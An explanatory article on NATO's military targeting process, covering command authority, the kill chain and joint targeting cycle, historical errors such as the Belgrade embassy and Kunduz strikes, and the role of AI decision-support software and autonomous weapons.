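# Military targeting in NATO and the use of AI between sensor and weapon

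## What military targeting is and where AI enters it

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to act against, check that the law and their orders allow it, match a weapon or some other means to it, and assess the result. In NATO, the North Atlantic alliance of 32 countries, the process runs through several headquarters, where intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders each do part of the work. Artificial intelligence (AI) has entered mainly as software that these people use. It picks out vehicles in images, ranks candidate targets and drafts summaries, and a person then decides whether to fire.

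### What counts as a target

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the targeting manual agreed by the member states, defines a target as an area, structure, object, person or group of people against which a force can use lethal or non-lethal means to create a physical or psychological effect. This definition is so broad that NATO's sample list of target sets (the categories from which commanders may pick targets) includes the general public and friendly or neutral media as well as missiles, air forces and electric power. The public and the media can be targets in this sense without any intent to attack them physically, because an operation may aim to change what people think, for instance with a broadcast.

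NATO therefore warns that calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack, and that a legal assessment must come first. It also warns that permission to send someone a message does not include permission to attack them. The United States still considers the definition too broad and has formally reserved the right to use its own, which defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the threat and that a force is considering for some action.

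NATO sorts targets into five types: facility, individual, virtual, equipment and organisation. An ammunition depot is a facility, and an enemy commander is an individual. Virtual targets exist in computers and networks, such as an online account or the control software of a power plant. Equipment covers aircraft, ships and vehicles, and an organisation is a body of people with a common function, such as an air defence brigade. The type matters for AI because it determines what sensors can detect. A camera in orbit can record the shape of a missile launcher but mostly cannot pick out a particular person, so software that looks for individuals uses indirect signs such as phone records. Sensors can detect an organisation only through its people, vehicles and radio traffic.

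### Who decides, and who owns the weapons

The North Atlantic Council, in which every member government has a seat, has political control. It sets the objectives of an operation and approves the target sets and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and how troops may use force. It also authorises a level of collateral damage, the military term for unintended deaths, injuries and destruction.

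The Council's instructions go to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), who directs all NATO operations from SHAPE, a headquarters near Mons in Belgium. By tradition the post is held by an American general or admiral who also commands US forces in Europe, according to NATO's *Allied Command Operations (ACO)*. Below SHAPE are three joint force commands, in Brunssum in the Netherlands, Naples in Italy and Norfolk in Virginia; "joint" means that they combine land, sea and air forces. When one of them runs an operation, it becomes a joint task force. Its commander is the central figure in targeting and approves the prioritised list of targets, which serves as a formal order to the component commands, the headquarters for each kind of force. The permanent component commands are in Izmir in Türkiye (land), Northwood in Britain (sea) and Ramstein in Germany (air).

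In February 2026 the allies agreed that European officers will lead all three of NATO's joint force commands, while Americans will lead all three component commands and keep the post of Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR). NATO is phasing in these changes over the coming years (NATO, 2026).

Target engagement authority is the right to approve a particular strike. Commanders who hold it may delegate some of it if their orders permit, and they must refer a target up the chain of command when its political sensitivity or the expected civilian harm exceeds their limits.

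These commanders rely on the forces that members provide for each operation, because NATO "does not possess military forces of its own", according to its *Troop contributions*. NATO does operate 14 AWACS radar planes from Geilenkirchen in Germany and five RQ-4D surveillance drones from Sigonella in Italy, but most other sensors belong to individual members. NATO's *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* describes Aquila, a shared supply of data from national and commercial satellites that 19 allies are building. NATO acknowledges that allies sometimes find it hard to share intelligence because of security concerns, their own procedures or incompatible technology.

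A NATO strike can need a second approval because national governments own the forces involved. A government that supplies an aircraft keeps a representative in the headquarters who can veto its part in an attack, even if the NATO commander has approved it. Software that speeds up the work of NATO's own staff does not by itself speed up that government's decision.

### One launcher through the kill chain

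The kill chain is the sequence of steps taken against a single target: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. NATO adds a step, exploit, between engage and assess, for using any opening the strike creates. The chain fits inside a slower planning cycle of six phases, which begins with the commander's guidance.

Suppose that during a war, a NATO member's satellite photographs a wooded valley. One image shows an eight-wheeled lorry carrying a missile, 300 metres from a farm.

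An imagery analyst has to find the launcher, but modern sensors deliver far more pictures than analysts can study. Image-recognition software can search every frame, draw a box around anything that resembles a launcher, and score how close the resemblance is. The analyst then looks at the boxes. The software may mark a timber lorry under a tarpaulin, or miss a well-hidden launcher, which no analyst will then see unless somebody also checks the unmarked frames. If the analyst judges that a box does show the launcher, the staff nominate the launcher as a time-sensitive target, meaning one that the joint commander has ranked as needing an immediate response because it is dangerous or will soon be gone.

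Fixing the launcher means establishing what it is and exactly where. The staff turn other sensors towards the valley, perhaps a drone with a video camera and an aircraft that picks up radio signals. Certified specialists measure the coordinates precisely enough for a weapon that steers to a point on the map. In 2021 NATO had no capability of its own for this and relied on its members. The staff also have to reach positive identification, which means being reasonably certain from the object's observed function and location that it is a valid military objective. Software can propose the nearest free drone and match the satellite's image with the drone's video and the radio signal. Somebody has to judge whether those reports describe one lorry or two, or at least accept the software's answer.

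The launcher may drive off, so the sensors track it until the strike is over. Tracking software keeps a marker on the lorry from frame to frame and can raise an alarm when trees hide it. A commander has to decide whether the launcher justifies keeping a drone over the valley when the drone is also needed elsewhere. Analysts also study the farm to learn who lives there and when people cross the yard.

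The decision to attack comes in the step confusingly called "target". The staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to the people at the farm, check the rules of engagement and make sure that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Matching software can rank the available weapons by distance, readiness and likely effect, and a language model can condense the file into a page for the commander. A legal adviser comments, and then the officer with target engagement authority approves or refuses the attack. In NATO's sample table of time-sensitive targets, an attack on a loaded Scud launcher (a lorry carrying a Soviet-designed ballistic missile) needs the approval of the joint task force commander, whereas a component commander may approve an attack on a dangerous anti-aircraft missile site. An air operations centre usually coordinates such strikes. So once the changes of February 2026 are complete,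 a European would probably decide whether to attack the launcher, and an American-led air command would coordinate the strike.

Software passes the launcher's coordinates to the aircraft. The crew then engages the launcher by releasing a missile, which an onboard computer steers. Someone watches the valley throughout, because the attackers should cancel or suspend the strike if it becomes clear that the object is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If a school bus stops at the farm a minute before release, the estimate of civilian harm that the commander approved is no longer valid.

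After the strike, analysts assess the result by comparing new images with old ones to establish whether the launcher was destroyed and what happened at the farm. Software can mark the differences between two images, and a language model can draft the report. But those differences do not establish whether the object that burned was the launcher or a decoy, so the commander has to rely on the analysts' opinion when deciding whether to strike again.

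### Three kinds of AI

The launcher's story involved image recognition, ranking software and language models, which have little in common beyond the label "AI". *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who debate military technology should avoid the word as far as possible and name the system they mean, because an objection to one system often does not apply to another. For example, a face-recognition program may be less accurate for some ethnic groups than for others. That objection makes little sense for a program that transcribes intercepted radio traffic, but such a program may mishandle a local dialect and flag a harmless expression as suspicious.

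Developers train an image-recognition program on a large number of pictures, many of them labelled, until it can tell launchers from lorries by their visual patterns. It can fail on pictures that differ from these examples, even if the only difference is snow, camouflage netting or an unfamiliar camera angle.

Ranking and matching software takes a list of weapons, as in the launcher case, or of possible targets or people, and puts it in order. The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli army system that journalists have described from interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Wood and colleagues write that Lavender gives each person a risk score based on signs such as phone contacts, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal attack. A related system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings and infrastructure.

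An error in a score for "probable fighter" is harder to catch than an error in identifying an object in a picture. If a picture appears to show a launcher in a valley, a second drone can usually check whether it is there. The score depends on which signs somebody chose and how heavily each one counts, and taking more photographs will not show that those choices were poor.

Language models produce text, and vendors advertise them for writing briefings, drafting reports and explaining what other systems have found. A model used this way affects what the commander reads about the launcher, though it does not search for the launcher itself. Such models typically make two kinds of mistake: they leave doubts out of a summary, or they state something confidently that nothing in the file supports.

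Commercial products combine several kinds of AI. MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, combines image recognition and text analysis, and lets users type questions in ordinary language. NATO's version of the Maven Smart System, also from Palantir, reached full technical operational capability in June 2026 and works with models from several developers, including Mistral and Meta, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). In *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, the alliance's communications agency, NCIA, advertises applications ranging from language models to machine learning. The accuracy of a system like Maven therefore depends on the function, the data and the task, so no single figure can describe it.

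### Decision support and autonomous weapons

At every step with the launcher, a person made the decision with advice from software. Such software is an AI decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and engages targets without further human action once a person has activated it.

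The same image-recognition program can be used for decision support or in an autonomous weapon. It is decision support when it marks possible launchers on an analyst's screen. A drone that carries the program and an explosive charge, and flies over the valley to hit any launcher the program recognises, is an autonomous weapon because nobody checks the identification before the explosion.

Autonomous weapons are not new. Wood and colleagues count among them anti-radar weapons such as the American Shrike and the Israeli Harpy, and point out that simple versions have existed for decades. Manufacturers now add AI to some of them. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, with an algorithm that can lock on to a fixed target in an emergency without the operator. It learned from more than 800,000 image frames, which sounds like a lot until one works out, as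 Wood and colleagues do, that at cinema speed this comes to less than ten hours of film. (The developers presumably chose the frames with care, so the comparison is a little unkind.)

Some weapons fall between the categories. TAF Drones, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that completes a drone's attack when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. A person may have chosen the target and flown the drone most of the way before the software takes over.

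Decision support carries risks even though a person remains involved. For weapons with limited autonomy, Wood and colleagues see the main worry as reliability, meaning whether the weapon hits what it should. Decision support raises that worry too, since a recommendation can rest on the same misreading of an image, and it adds another about the person who receives the advice. The way a screen presents a recommendation can make the commander more likely to accept it, and a commander may be glad to hand over the hardest part of the judgment. Governments disagree about how much a person must understand and be able to refuse before the word "control" applies.

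Most AI in NATO's targeting is decision support, in large part because of what the alliance itself owns. It has headquarters, databases and some surveillance aircraft, so it buys software for staff work. Any autonomous weapons in NATO operations come from member states, which bring their national restrictions with them. NATO's procedures also give a commander the authority for a strike, a decision that an autonomous weapon would make without a person. And only one of the six steps in the kill chain involves firing; the others consist mostly of gathering, comparing and passing on information.

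## How NATO's targeting process developed

NATO developed its methods for gathering and checking information about targets through operations in Iraq, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Libya between 1991 and 2015. In some cases, forces were too slow to catch a target or to get permission to attack it. In several of the worst cases, they had enough time but still attacked the wrong building or the wrong people.

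### Scud launchers in Iraq

The Gulf War of 1991 was not a NATO operation, but several members fought in the American-led coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq fired Scud missiles from lorries that could drive away soon afterwards. Keaney and Cohen (1993), in *Gulf War Air Power Survey Summary Report*, the US Air Force's official study of the air war, counted 42 occasions when crews of patrolling strike aircraft saw a Scud launch. The crews located the launcher well enough to release a weapon on only eight of those occasions.

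In a later study of missile defence, Kipphut concluded that finding and destroying mobile launchers takes a great deal of time and resources. The sensor-to-shooter time, from first detecting a target to engaging it with a weapon, was often longer than the launcher stayed in place. But faster messages would not have helped much in those 42 cases, because an armed aircraft was already in the area and its crew knew roughly where to look. Keaney and Cohen blame the aircraft's sensors, which had very little chance of picking out a launcher even when other sensors supplied coordinates almost at once.

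The coalition also misjudged its results. Crews reported hitting about 100 mobile launchers. According to the US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*, most and possibly all of these were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scuds to a sensor. Commanders had announced that 16 mobile launchers were destroyed. Iraq maintained that it had lost none to air attack, and *Time* reported that nobody had evidence to disprove this.

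### Kosovo: two weeks for an approval

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its forces' violence against Kosovo's Albanians. The allies had planned for two days of strikes and approved only about 50 targets beforehand, according to *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. When Yugoslavia did not give in, NATO needed many more targets, and allied governments wanted to examine each one. They feared that civilian deaths would turn the public against the war and split the alliance.

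A proposed fixed target, such as a bridge or a factory, could therefore go from the commanding general to the American leadership, the North Atlantic Council and individual governments. This often added two weeks. Of 778 fixed targets the general approved, 495 needed higher approval, and more than 150 were still waiting when the war ended. Staff would propose several targets that together would shut down an oil refinery, and receive permission for only some of them. Governments also withdrew approvals while aircraft were on their way. Later in the war, they began letting the general decide alone on fixed targets with fewer than 20 expected civilian casualties.

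Officially, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe selected the targets and each nation made sure its own attacks were legitimate, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1999). General Michael Short, in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, remembered that politicians in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin approved the fixed targets, and that the air commander could decide only on mobile ones. Some senior American officials told GAO that political restrictions, including this review, had made the war two or three times longer. They were guessing how the war would have gone without the restrictions, and the claim comes from officers who had wanted to hit Belgrade harder from the start. GAO observed that the alliance stayed united, perhaps because of the restrictions.

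### The embassy in Belgrade

These reviews did not prevent the best-known error of the war, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999. An American bomber hit the embassy and killed three Chinese journalists. The crew had orders to destroy the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that supported the Yugoslav military. According to the Los Angeles Times (1999), the headquarters was the only target of the campaign that the CIA had selected.

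In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, Tenet (1999), then director of the CIA, explained the error to Congress. American intelligence officers had the directorate's street address, but an air strike needs coordinates. In mid-April an officer consulted three maps, none of which showed the directorate or the embassy's current site. The officer then estimated the position with a technique that soldiers learn for locating distant points on land, which gives only an approximate answer. The position he chose was that of the embassy, about 300 metres from the directorate's headquarters.

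Staff next searched several databases for protected sites nearby. Every database that listed the embassy gave the address it had left in 1996, some four miles away, although American officials had since visited the new building. Reviewers also compared the coordinates on the target sheet with a database entry, but an analyst had entered the same wrong location there, so the comparison could not reveal the error. Nobody at three CIA meetings about the target asked how the officer had found the location, and the file contained no warning that the location was uncertain.

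One intelligence officer who was not working on the target had doubts about it, remembering that the directorate stood a block away, and telephoned the American task force in Naples three days before the strike. On the day of the strike, the officer learned that the building was on that night's list and called again, but the aircraft had already left. Staff in Europe understood the officer to mean that the building belonged to the directorate and was still a legitimate target.

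Hamre (1999), then deputy secretary of defence, said in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* that senior officers who approved targets asked whether a target was legitimate and what harm an attack might do, but normally assumed that its location was correct. This explains the error better than lack of time does, since about three weeks passed between the mistaken estimate and the bombing. Tenet added that the databases existed to catalogue targets, so embassies received little attention. Hess (2000) reported in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* that Tenet had raised the poor state of the databases in a secret document two months before the strike.

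Tenet and Hamre both represented organisations that had made the mistake, and China at first rejected the American explanation. But the congressional committee interviewed the officers on both ends of the telephone calls and agreed that nobody involved had believed the target was an embassy. Tenet promised that American agencies would report whenever an embassy moved. Hamre suggested that each target file describe how staff had established the location.

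Hamre counted 30 cases of unintended damage among more than 900 targets attacked, and said the embassy was the only case in which planners had placed a legitimate target in the wrong building. Aircrews made a different kind of error near Djakovica on 14 April, when they bombed vehicles carrying refugees and killed some 70 to 75 people. The aircraft flew at 15,000 feet to avoid air defences, and from that height the vehicles looked military to the naked eye. NATO acknowledged that they looked like tractors on the cockpit video. Commanders suspended the attack once doubts arose, and Short later told crews not to attack military vehicles when civilian ones were among them. A committee at the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reviewed the attack and recommended against a criminal investigation.

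### Two strikes at Kunduz

In September 2009, when NATO led the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a river sandbank near the German base at Kunduz. The German commander, Colonel Georg Klein, feared an attack on the base and asked for an air strike. Video from an aircraft showed a crowd around the tankers, but not which people were fighters and which were villagers who had come for fuel. Klein relied on a single informant, who insisted by telephone that only insurgents were there. To get American jets, Klein reported that troops were in contact with the enemy, although no NATO troops were at the river. The pilots suggested flying low first to scatter the crowd. Klein refused, and they dropped two bombs. Germany later paid the families of 91 people killed in the strike.

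The tankers were stuck, so there was time for another check. Two months earlier, ISAF's commander had restricted air strikes that endangered civilians, so the rules already required more caution than Klein showed. The main change in Germany was legal. In a reservation to NATO's 2008 targeting manual, Germany had accepted military force against "terrorists" in ISAF operations only under two specific rules of engagement. In February 2010 the German government began to describe the fighting as an armed conflict in the legal sense, in which soldiers may attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat. This clarified the legal position of German officers but did not help them identify the people at a target.

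On 3 October 2015, an American gunship supporting Afghan and American special forces in the city of Kunduz destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a government building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had occupied. According to the investigation US Central Command published the following April, the crew had taken off early without the no-strike list, which identifies protected places, and could not receive it in flight because of a communications fault. They moved further out to avoid a missile, which made their sensors less accurate, and the coordinates they had been given led them to an open field. They then searched for a building that matched the spoken description and identified the hospital as the target.

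Unlike in Belgrade, the record here was correct, and the hospital was on the no-strike list. Headquarters had both the list and, shortly before the crew fired, the hospital's coordinates, but nobody there matched them in time. American commanders afterwards required crews to load the list into the aircraft's systems before take-off.

### Libya and the shortage of targeting staff

In 2011 NATO took over the air campaign in Libya under a UN mandate to protect civilians. European allies flew many of the strikes but depended on the United States for surveillance and for the staff who prepare targets. Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, complained that June that NATO's air operations centre had needed many extra targeting specialists, mainly Americans. Even with them, he said, the centre was struggling to launch about 150 flights a day, though it was designed to handle more than 300.

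Hart (2025) writes in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* that NATO struggled to deal with even 20 to 30 targets a day. Hart, a retired British intelligence officer, recalls a colleague's frustration with "Post-it note" methods. He attributes much of the difficulty to the targeting organisation, not only to a lack of aircraft. Targeting specialists need formal training and accreditation, so commanders cannot simply reassign other staff when a war begins.

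NATO's main problem in Libya was capacity, but it was not the only one. A UN commission of inquiry judged the campaign highly precise, but found that five of the 20 NATO strikes it examined had killed a total of 60 civilians.

### Three editions of the manual

In 2001, NATO was still developing its doctrine for joint operations, according to GAO. The United States was ahead, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Targeting* (2002) set out a six-phase cycle very close to the one NATO uses now. It also defined time-sensitive targets in words that NATO largely adopted in 2008. NATO revised its targeting manual in 2016 and 2021.

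| | 2008 | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sensitive targets | A chapter | An annex | An annex |
| Intelligence support | Part of a chapter | Part of a chapter | A chapter |
| Meaning of "timeliness" | Pass information on quickly | Pass information on quickly | Prepare targets well before a war |
| Accuracy of information | Among the principles | Not among the principles | In the definitions of quality control and validation |

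The 2008 edition devoted a chapter to the kind of target that had escaped in Iraq. Its principles also covered the kind of failure seen in Belgrade. They stated that staff should not select information to fit a preconceived idea, and should portray a situation as it is and "not how the analyst (or the commander) might like it to be". NATO dropped both points from the list of principles in the 2016 edition, which focused more on combining weapons with non-lethal means, such as messages, and on influencing groups other than the enemy. The United States objected to targeting anyone but a named adversary.

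NATO returned to verification in 2021 by defining two checks. In quality control, intelligence staff assess whether the information behind a target is accurate. In target validation, operations staff confirm that the target fits the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement, and that the sources are accurate and credible. A board, normally under the joint commander, then places the target on a target list. In 1999, a board that took the check on sources seriously would have asked how the CIA had turned a street address into coordinates. Asking only whether an embassy stood nearby would not have revealed the mistake, because the databases wrongly showed none there.

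The same edition formally defined positive identification. The definition covers both function and location, and the errors of 1999 show why. In Belgrade, the planners knew the directorate's function but had the wrong location for it. At Djakovica, the crews could see where the vehicles were but misjudged what they were.

The 2021 edition also defines target engagement authority and requires the operation plan to record who holds it. Staff can therefore know from the start what each commander may approve, whereas in Kosovo the general received part of this authority only during the campaign. Governments can still keep sensitive decisions for themselves, so the definition does more to clarify who decides than to speed up approval.

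Participants in a 2018 workshop at Bydgoszcz, Poland, proposed the chapter on intelligence support. NATO also set up the Centralised Targeting Capacity at RAF Molesworth in eastern England, and wrote to member governments about it in February 2020. Its staff study how an opponent's systems fit together, prepare files on individual targets, assess damage after strikes and coordinate members' help. In peacetime they would probably also manage the list of candidate targets. NATO now has a permanent body for work that it had to staff largely with Americans in 2011.

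Hart considers this far from enough for a war against a major power, which would require hundreds of strikes a day. Hart wants AI and cloud computing to raise capacity more than tenfold without more staff, and would let software direct some strikes with no person involved. Hart offers no measurements to support the tenfold figure. Hart also advises Oracle, which sells cloud computing. Such a system would still need someone to keep the records of embassies and hospitals up to date.

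## The joint targeting cycle, from political guidance to strike assessment

NATO's joint targeting cycle has six phases, which run from political guidance to the assessment of strike results. The kill chain runs inside this cycle. The cycle covers all the targets of a campaign, so at any moment the staff have some targets under study, others awaiting approval and others already hit.

NATO set out the cycle in the 2021 edition of its targeting manual, Edition B, which appears to still be in force. GlobalSpec's catalogue of technical standards listed that edition as active and most current in June 2026, and the British government's entry for *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting (AJP-3.9)* (2017) lists nothing later. Two more recent NATO manuals, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) and *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026), add some details.

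An ammunition depot is a convenient example because it stays in one place, which leaves time for every phase. Suppose an enemy depot has twelve earth-covered bunkers and a railway siding, and is a kilometre from a village.

### Phase 1: the commander's guidance

The North Atlantic Council states the aims and limits of the operation. SHAPE turns these into a strategic plan, and the joint task force's headquarters writes a more detailed one. SHAPE's targeting staff, the Joint Effects Branch, draft the target sets with that headquarters. The drafts go to SACEUR, then to the Military Committee, where officers represent the member states, and finally to the Council for approval.

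The depot belongs to the target set "military supply and storage". If the Council has approved that set, the staff may start preparing an attack on the depot. Otherwise the joint commander has to send a request back up the same chain.

This phase produces the targeting annex to the operation plan. The annex records who may approve which strikes, what evidence is enough for positive identification, and how the staff will estimate civilian harm and measure success. The joint commander can add to it later through coordination orders.

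Vague aims at this point cause trouble in every later phase. If the aim is to "weaken the enemy's logistics", the staff cannot tell whether the depot matters or whether destroying it worked. They can judge both if the aim is to "halve the artillery fire on the northern front within two weeks", because analysts can find out whether the depot supplies those guns with shells and count how often they fire after the strike. NATO therefore asks for results that are observable, measurable and achievable. Even a clear plan can be too small, as the allies found in Kosovo.

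Taking part in the planning probably helps the people who run the targeting. NATO (2025), in an article from its Joint Warfare Centre, describes two corps headquarters that helped plan the exercise Trident Jaguar 2018 and were then able to follow the alliance's targeting policy and doctrine when they carried out the plan. This is thin evidence, because it comes from two headquarters in one exercise.

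### Phase 2: target development

Intelligence staff begin with the enemy's supply system and work down to ammunition storage, the depot, and finally its bunkers and siding. They want to know what the enemy would lose if the depot were put out of action and how quickly another could replace it. Their first source is NATO's integrated database of sites in the regions the alliance watches, which contains hospitals as well as possible targets.

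The analysts first establish the depot's identity, location, function, significance and physical description, a stage NATO calls basic target development. In the intermediate stage, they finish describing how the depot works and assess how the enemy might compensate for its loss. Once the file meets the standards in the targeting annex, the depot goes on the candidate target list, which holds possible targets that nobody has yet validated.

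Intelligence staff then coordinate quality control of the file at least one level above the joint task force, so the review includes staff outside the headquarters that wants the strike. Next, the file goes to the Target Validation Board, which the joint commander or a delegate chairs with support from intelligence, operations and legal staff. If the board validates the depot, it adds the depot to the joint target list. The depot is now a valid target, but nobody has yet ordered an attack.

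A second check adds little if it relies on the same data as the first, as happened in Belgrade. NATO's integrated database comes mainly from an American one, so an analyst who compares the two may find the same error in both and miss it. A new photograph of the depot or a report from another source would be a better check.

Responsibility for validation can also be unclear. In its 2021 manual, NATO assigns the task to the Target Validation Board, to the Joint Targeting Coordination Board, which handles the target lists, and, in one paragraph, to a working group that coordinates the analysts. NATO's 2026 air manual still names both boards. The operation plan has to specify who is responsible, or each group may assume that another has examined the sources.

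Validation can also go out of date. An enemy who expects war may empty the depot, and an attack based on a peacetime file would then hit empty bunkers. NATO's 2021 manual contradicts itself on how much to prepare in advance. One passage postpones the last and most detailed stage of target development until a crisis is declared, while another includes that stage in peacetime work. Early preparation saves time, but it requires keeping the files current.

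### Phase 3: capabilities analysis

The staff now work out what the force could do to the depot and what else might happen as a result. They look for its critical elements, the parts it cannot function without. If heavy shells can leave only by rail, cutting the siding might achieve as much as destroying twelve bunkers, at less risk to the village.

One alternative to bombing the depot is to have a member state's cyber unit disable the software that tracks its stock. Such units remain under national control, and NATO accepts that its staff may know little about how they work. The member state still has to reveal enough for a legal review. Specialists in information operations also comment on the proposed attack, since the enemy may use pictures of it as propaganda.

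If the staff prefer a bomb, they begin advanced target development, which adds exact coordinates, a suitable weapon and an estimate of civilian harm. In 2021 NATO depended on its members for some of the automated tools for this work. Technical data on a weapon usually stay with the countries that use it, and other allies may not have access to the computer models. An officer may therefore have to accept another country's estimate without being able to repeat the calculation.

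The phase ends with a list of targets that components or member states propose for attack, called the target nomination list, and a first draft of the joint prioritised target list. The analysis may assume a weapon that is not used in the end, because the attacking unit may choose a different one from its stock. If the headquarters assumed a small guided bomb and the squadron loads a larger one, the estimate for the village is no longer valid.

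### Phase 4: the commander's decision

Several groups handle the draft list before the joint commander sees it. The Joint Targeting Working Group prepares the files, and the Joint Fires and Effects Working Group matches targets with the means to act against them. The Joint Targeting Coordination Board, with members from the headquarters and every component, then reviews the result. The commander directs the whole force through a higher body, the Joint Coordination Board. According to NATO's air manual, this board should plan about three to ten days ahead.

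Much of the discussion is about which targets to strike first. The land component might want the depot destroyed at once because its soldiers are under artillery fire, while the air component might want to use the same aircraft against radars first. Intelligence staff might object to both plans if the depot's radio traffic reveals where the shells are going, because an attack would end that source of information. NATO expects the staff to weigh such losses of intelligence before they rank the targets.

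The joint prioritised target list covers a set period. Once the commander has approved it, the headquarters divides it into a prioritised target list for each component. The component that nominated a target does not necessarily attack it. For example, the air component might receive the depot that the land component nominated.

The commander has to trust what the staff present, and a short briefing can easily omit a doubt. NATO requires formal records of decisions and the advice behind them, particularly in phases 2 and 4. These records help investigators after a mistake, but they help the commander only if the briefing includes the doubts they contain.

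### Phase 5: mission planning and execution

Each component turns its list into orders for its own units. In the air component, targeting staff match weapons to targets, and planners divide the available flights among the tasks in a master plan. The air commander approves the plan, and the staff turn it into an air tasking order, which normally covers 24 hours of flying. NATO describes the air cycle as lasting 72 hours, so the staff are usually preparing several orders at once.

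A decision made on Monday might therefore put the depot in Thursday's order. If families who have fled the fighting move into its barracks on Wednesday, that news has to pass through several staffs before it reaches the crew. A similar gap in communication between headquarters and crew contributed to the attack on the hospital in Kunduz.

Component commanders must ensure that the targets they pass on are valid and approved. The officers below them still have their own legal duties, so a pilot who sees children in the yard cannot rely on Monday's approval. The air headquarters can also divert the aircraft to a more urgent target on the day and leave the depot for a later order.

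### Phase 6: assessment

Suppose the aircraft attack on Thursday and nine of the twelve bunkers collapse. Besides this physical result, analysts have to judge the functional result, which is whether the depot can still supply shells, and the effect on the wider system, which is whether the guns at the front fire less. The nine bunkers may have been empty, or a second depot may make up for the loss.

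Intelligence staff lead the damage assessment, and operations staff assess whether the weapons worked as expected. Certified analysts document the unintended damage. NATO also requires a way of tracking civilian casualties and suggests recording their sex and age, so that planners can reduce the harm in later attacks. The staff use these findings to recommend that the commander attack the depot again, remove it from the list or deal with the consequences for the village.

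NATO separates measures of performance, which show whether a unit carried out its task, from measures of effectiveness, which show whether the task brought the commander closer to the objective. Hitting nine bunkers, for example, counts towards performance. NATO acknowledges that units in the field can rarely judge effectiveness, so the joint headquarters does most of that work.

The assessment can continue for days or weeks, according to NATO's air manual, but a new air tasking order usually comes out every day, so the staff may have to decide on a second attack before they know the result of the first. The crews' reports can be badly wrong, as they were with the Scud launchers in Iraq. Public statements raise a similar problem, because NATO wants to be "first with the truth" after a mistake but may not know the truth for some time.

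### What the lists mean

By the end of the cycle, the depot has appeared on several lists with similar names. NATO keeps most of these lists in one program, the NATO Joint Targeting System, along with an electronic folder on each target.

| List | Contents | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate target list | Possible targets awaiting validation | Centralised Targeting Capacity in peacetime, probably the joint task force in a crisis |
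| Joint target list | Valid targets without an order to attack | Joint commander, through the validation board |
| Restricted target list | Valid targets with limits on what forces may do to them | Joint commander or a higher authority |
| No-strike list | Sites and entities protected by law or policy | Council for protected status, joint headquarters for upkeep |
| Target nomination list | Targets proposed for attack | Components, member states and other contributors |
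| Joint prioritised target list | Approved targets in order of priority | Joint commander |
| Prioritised target list | One component's share of the approved targets | Joint commander, who allocates the targets |

A restricted target is a lawful target that forces may attack only under certain conditions, or not at all for the time being. A commander might allow an attack on a depot only at night, when the nearby road is empty, or forbid it during peace talks. The target's entry on the restricted target list has to state the exact restriction, how long it lasts and who may lift it. Without these details, a temporary political restriction could remain in force after people have forgotten the reason for it.

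The no-strike list would include the village clinic. Forces must not attack an entry on this list unless it has lost its protection, for instance because the enemy has turned an empty clinic into a command post. Even then, if the Council or SACEUR put the clinic on the list, the joint commander needs approval to remove it before an attack. Self-defence is an exception, within the limits of the law.

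A clinic is legally protected whether or not it is on the list, but if it is missing, staff who search the list for sites near the depot will find no warning.

### Who may approve the attack

SACEUR passes the Council's limits on target sets and collateral damage to the joint commander, and may keep some decisions. The joint commander can delegate target engagement authority to the component commanders. When aircraft support troops in contact with the enemy, the authority to clear weapon release can go as far down as the controller directing the aircraft, but the commander of the supported troops remains responsible.

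If the expected harm to the village exceeds the joint commander's limit, the case goes to SHAPE. A Strategic Targeting Board there either returns it for more work or forwards it to a Target Clearance Board, which presents it to SACEUR. SACEUR can approve the attack, reject it or refer it to the Council. The same boards handle requests to attack a restricted target, to take a site off the no-strike list or to attack something outside the approved target sets. Only the authority that imposed a restriction can lift it.

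Some targets need this review from the start, however small the expected harm. NATO calls them sensitive targets, and attacking one requires approval from the strategic level, a national government, or both. Planners try to identify them in the first two phases and place them on the restricted list once they are valid. If the depot also held chemical weapons, for example, the Council might want to make the decision itself.

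National governments can run separate reviews of targets that NATO does not consider sensitive. If the government supplying the aircraft accepts less civilian harm than the Council does, its representative has to refer the depot to the capital. NATO asks governments to announce such requirements well in advance so that planners can allow time for them. It also requires the host nation's consent for targeting on its territory. Targeting a depot that an invader had set up inside an allied country would therefore also require the consent of that country's government.

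Even if the estimated harm to the village falls below the limit set by the Council, the law still requires the commander to decide whether that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage of attacking this depot. A risk that is justified to save a city from shelling may not be justified to destroy a nearly empty depot. The manual allows NATO's guidance to be stricter than the law but never more permissive.

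Legal advisers should take part from the beginning and can ask for more intelligence before they give an opinion, but they do not make the decision. Commanders remain responsible for targeting even when their lawyers have agreed with every step and that agreement is on record.

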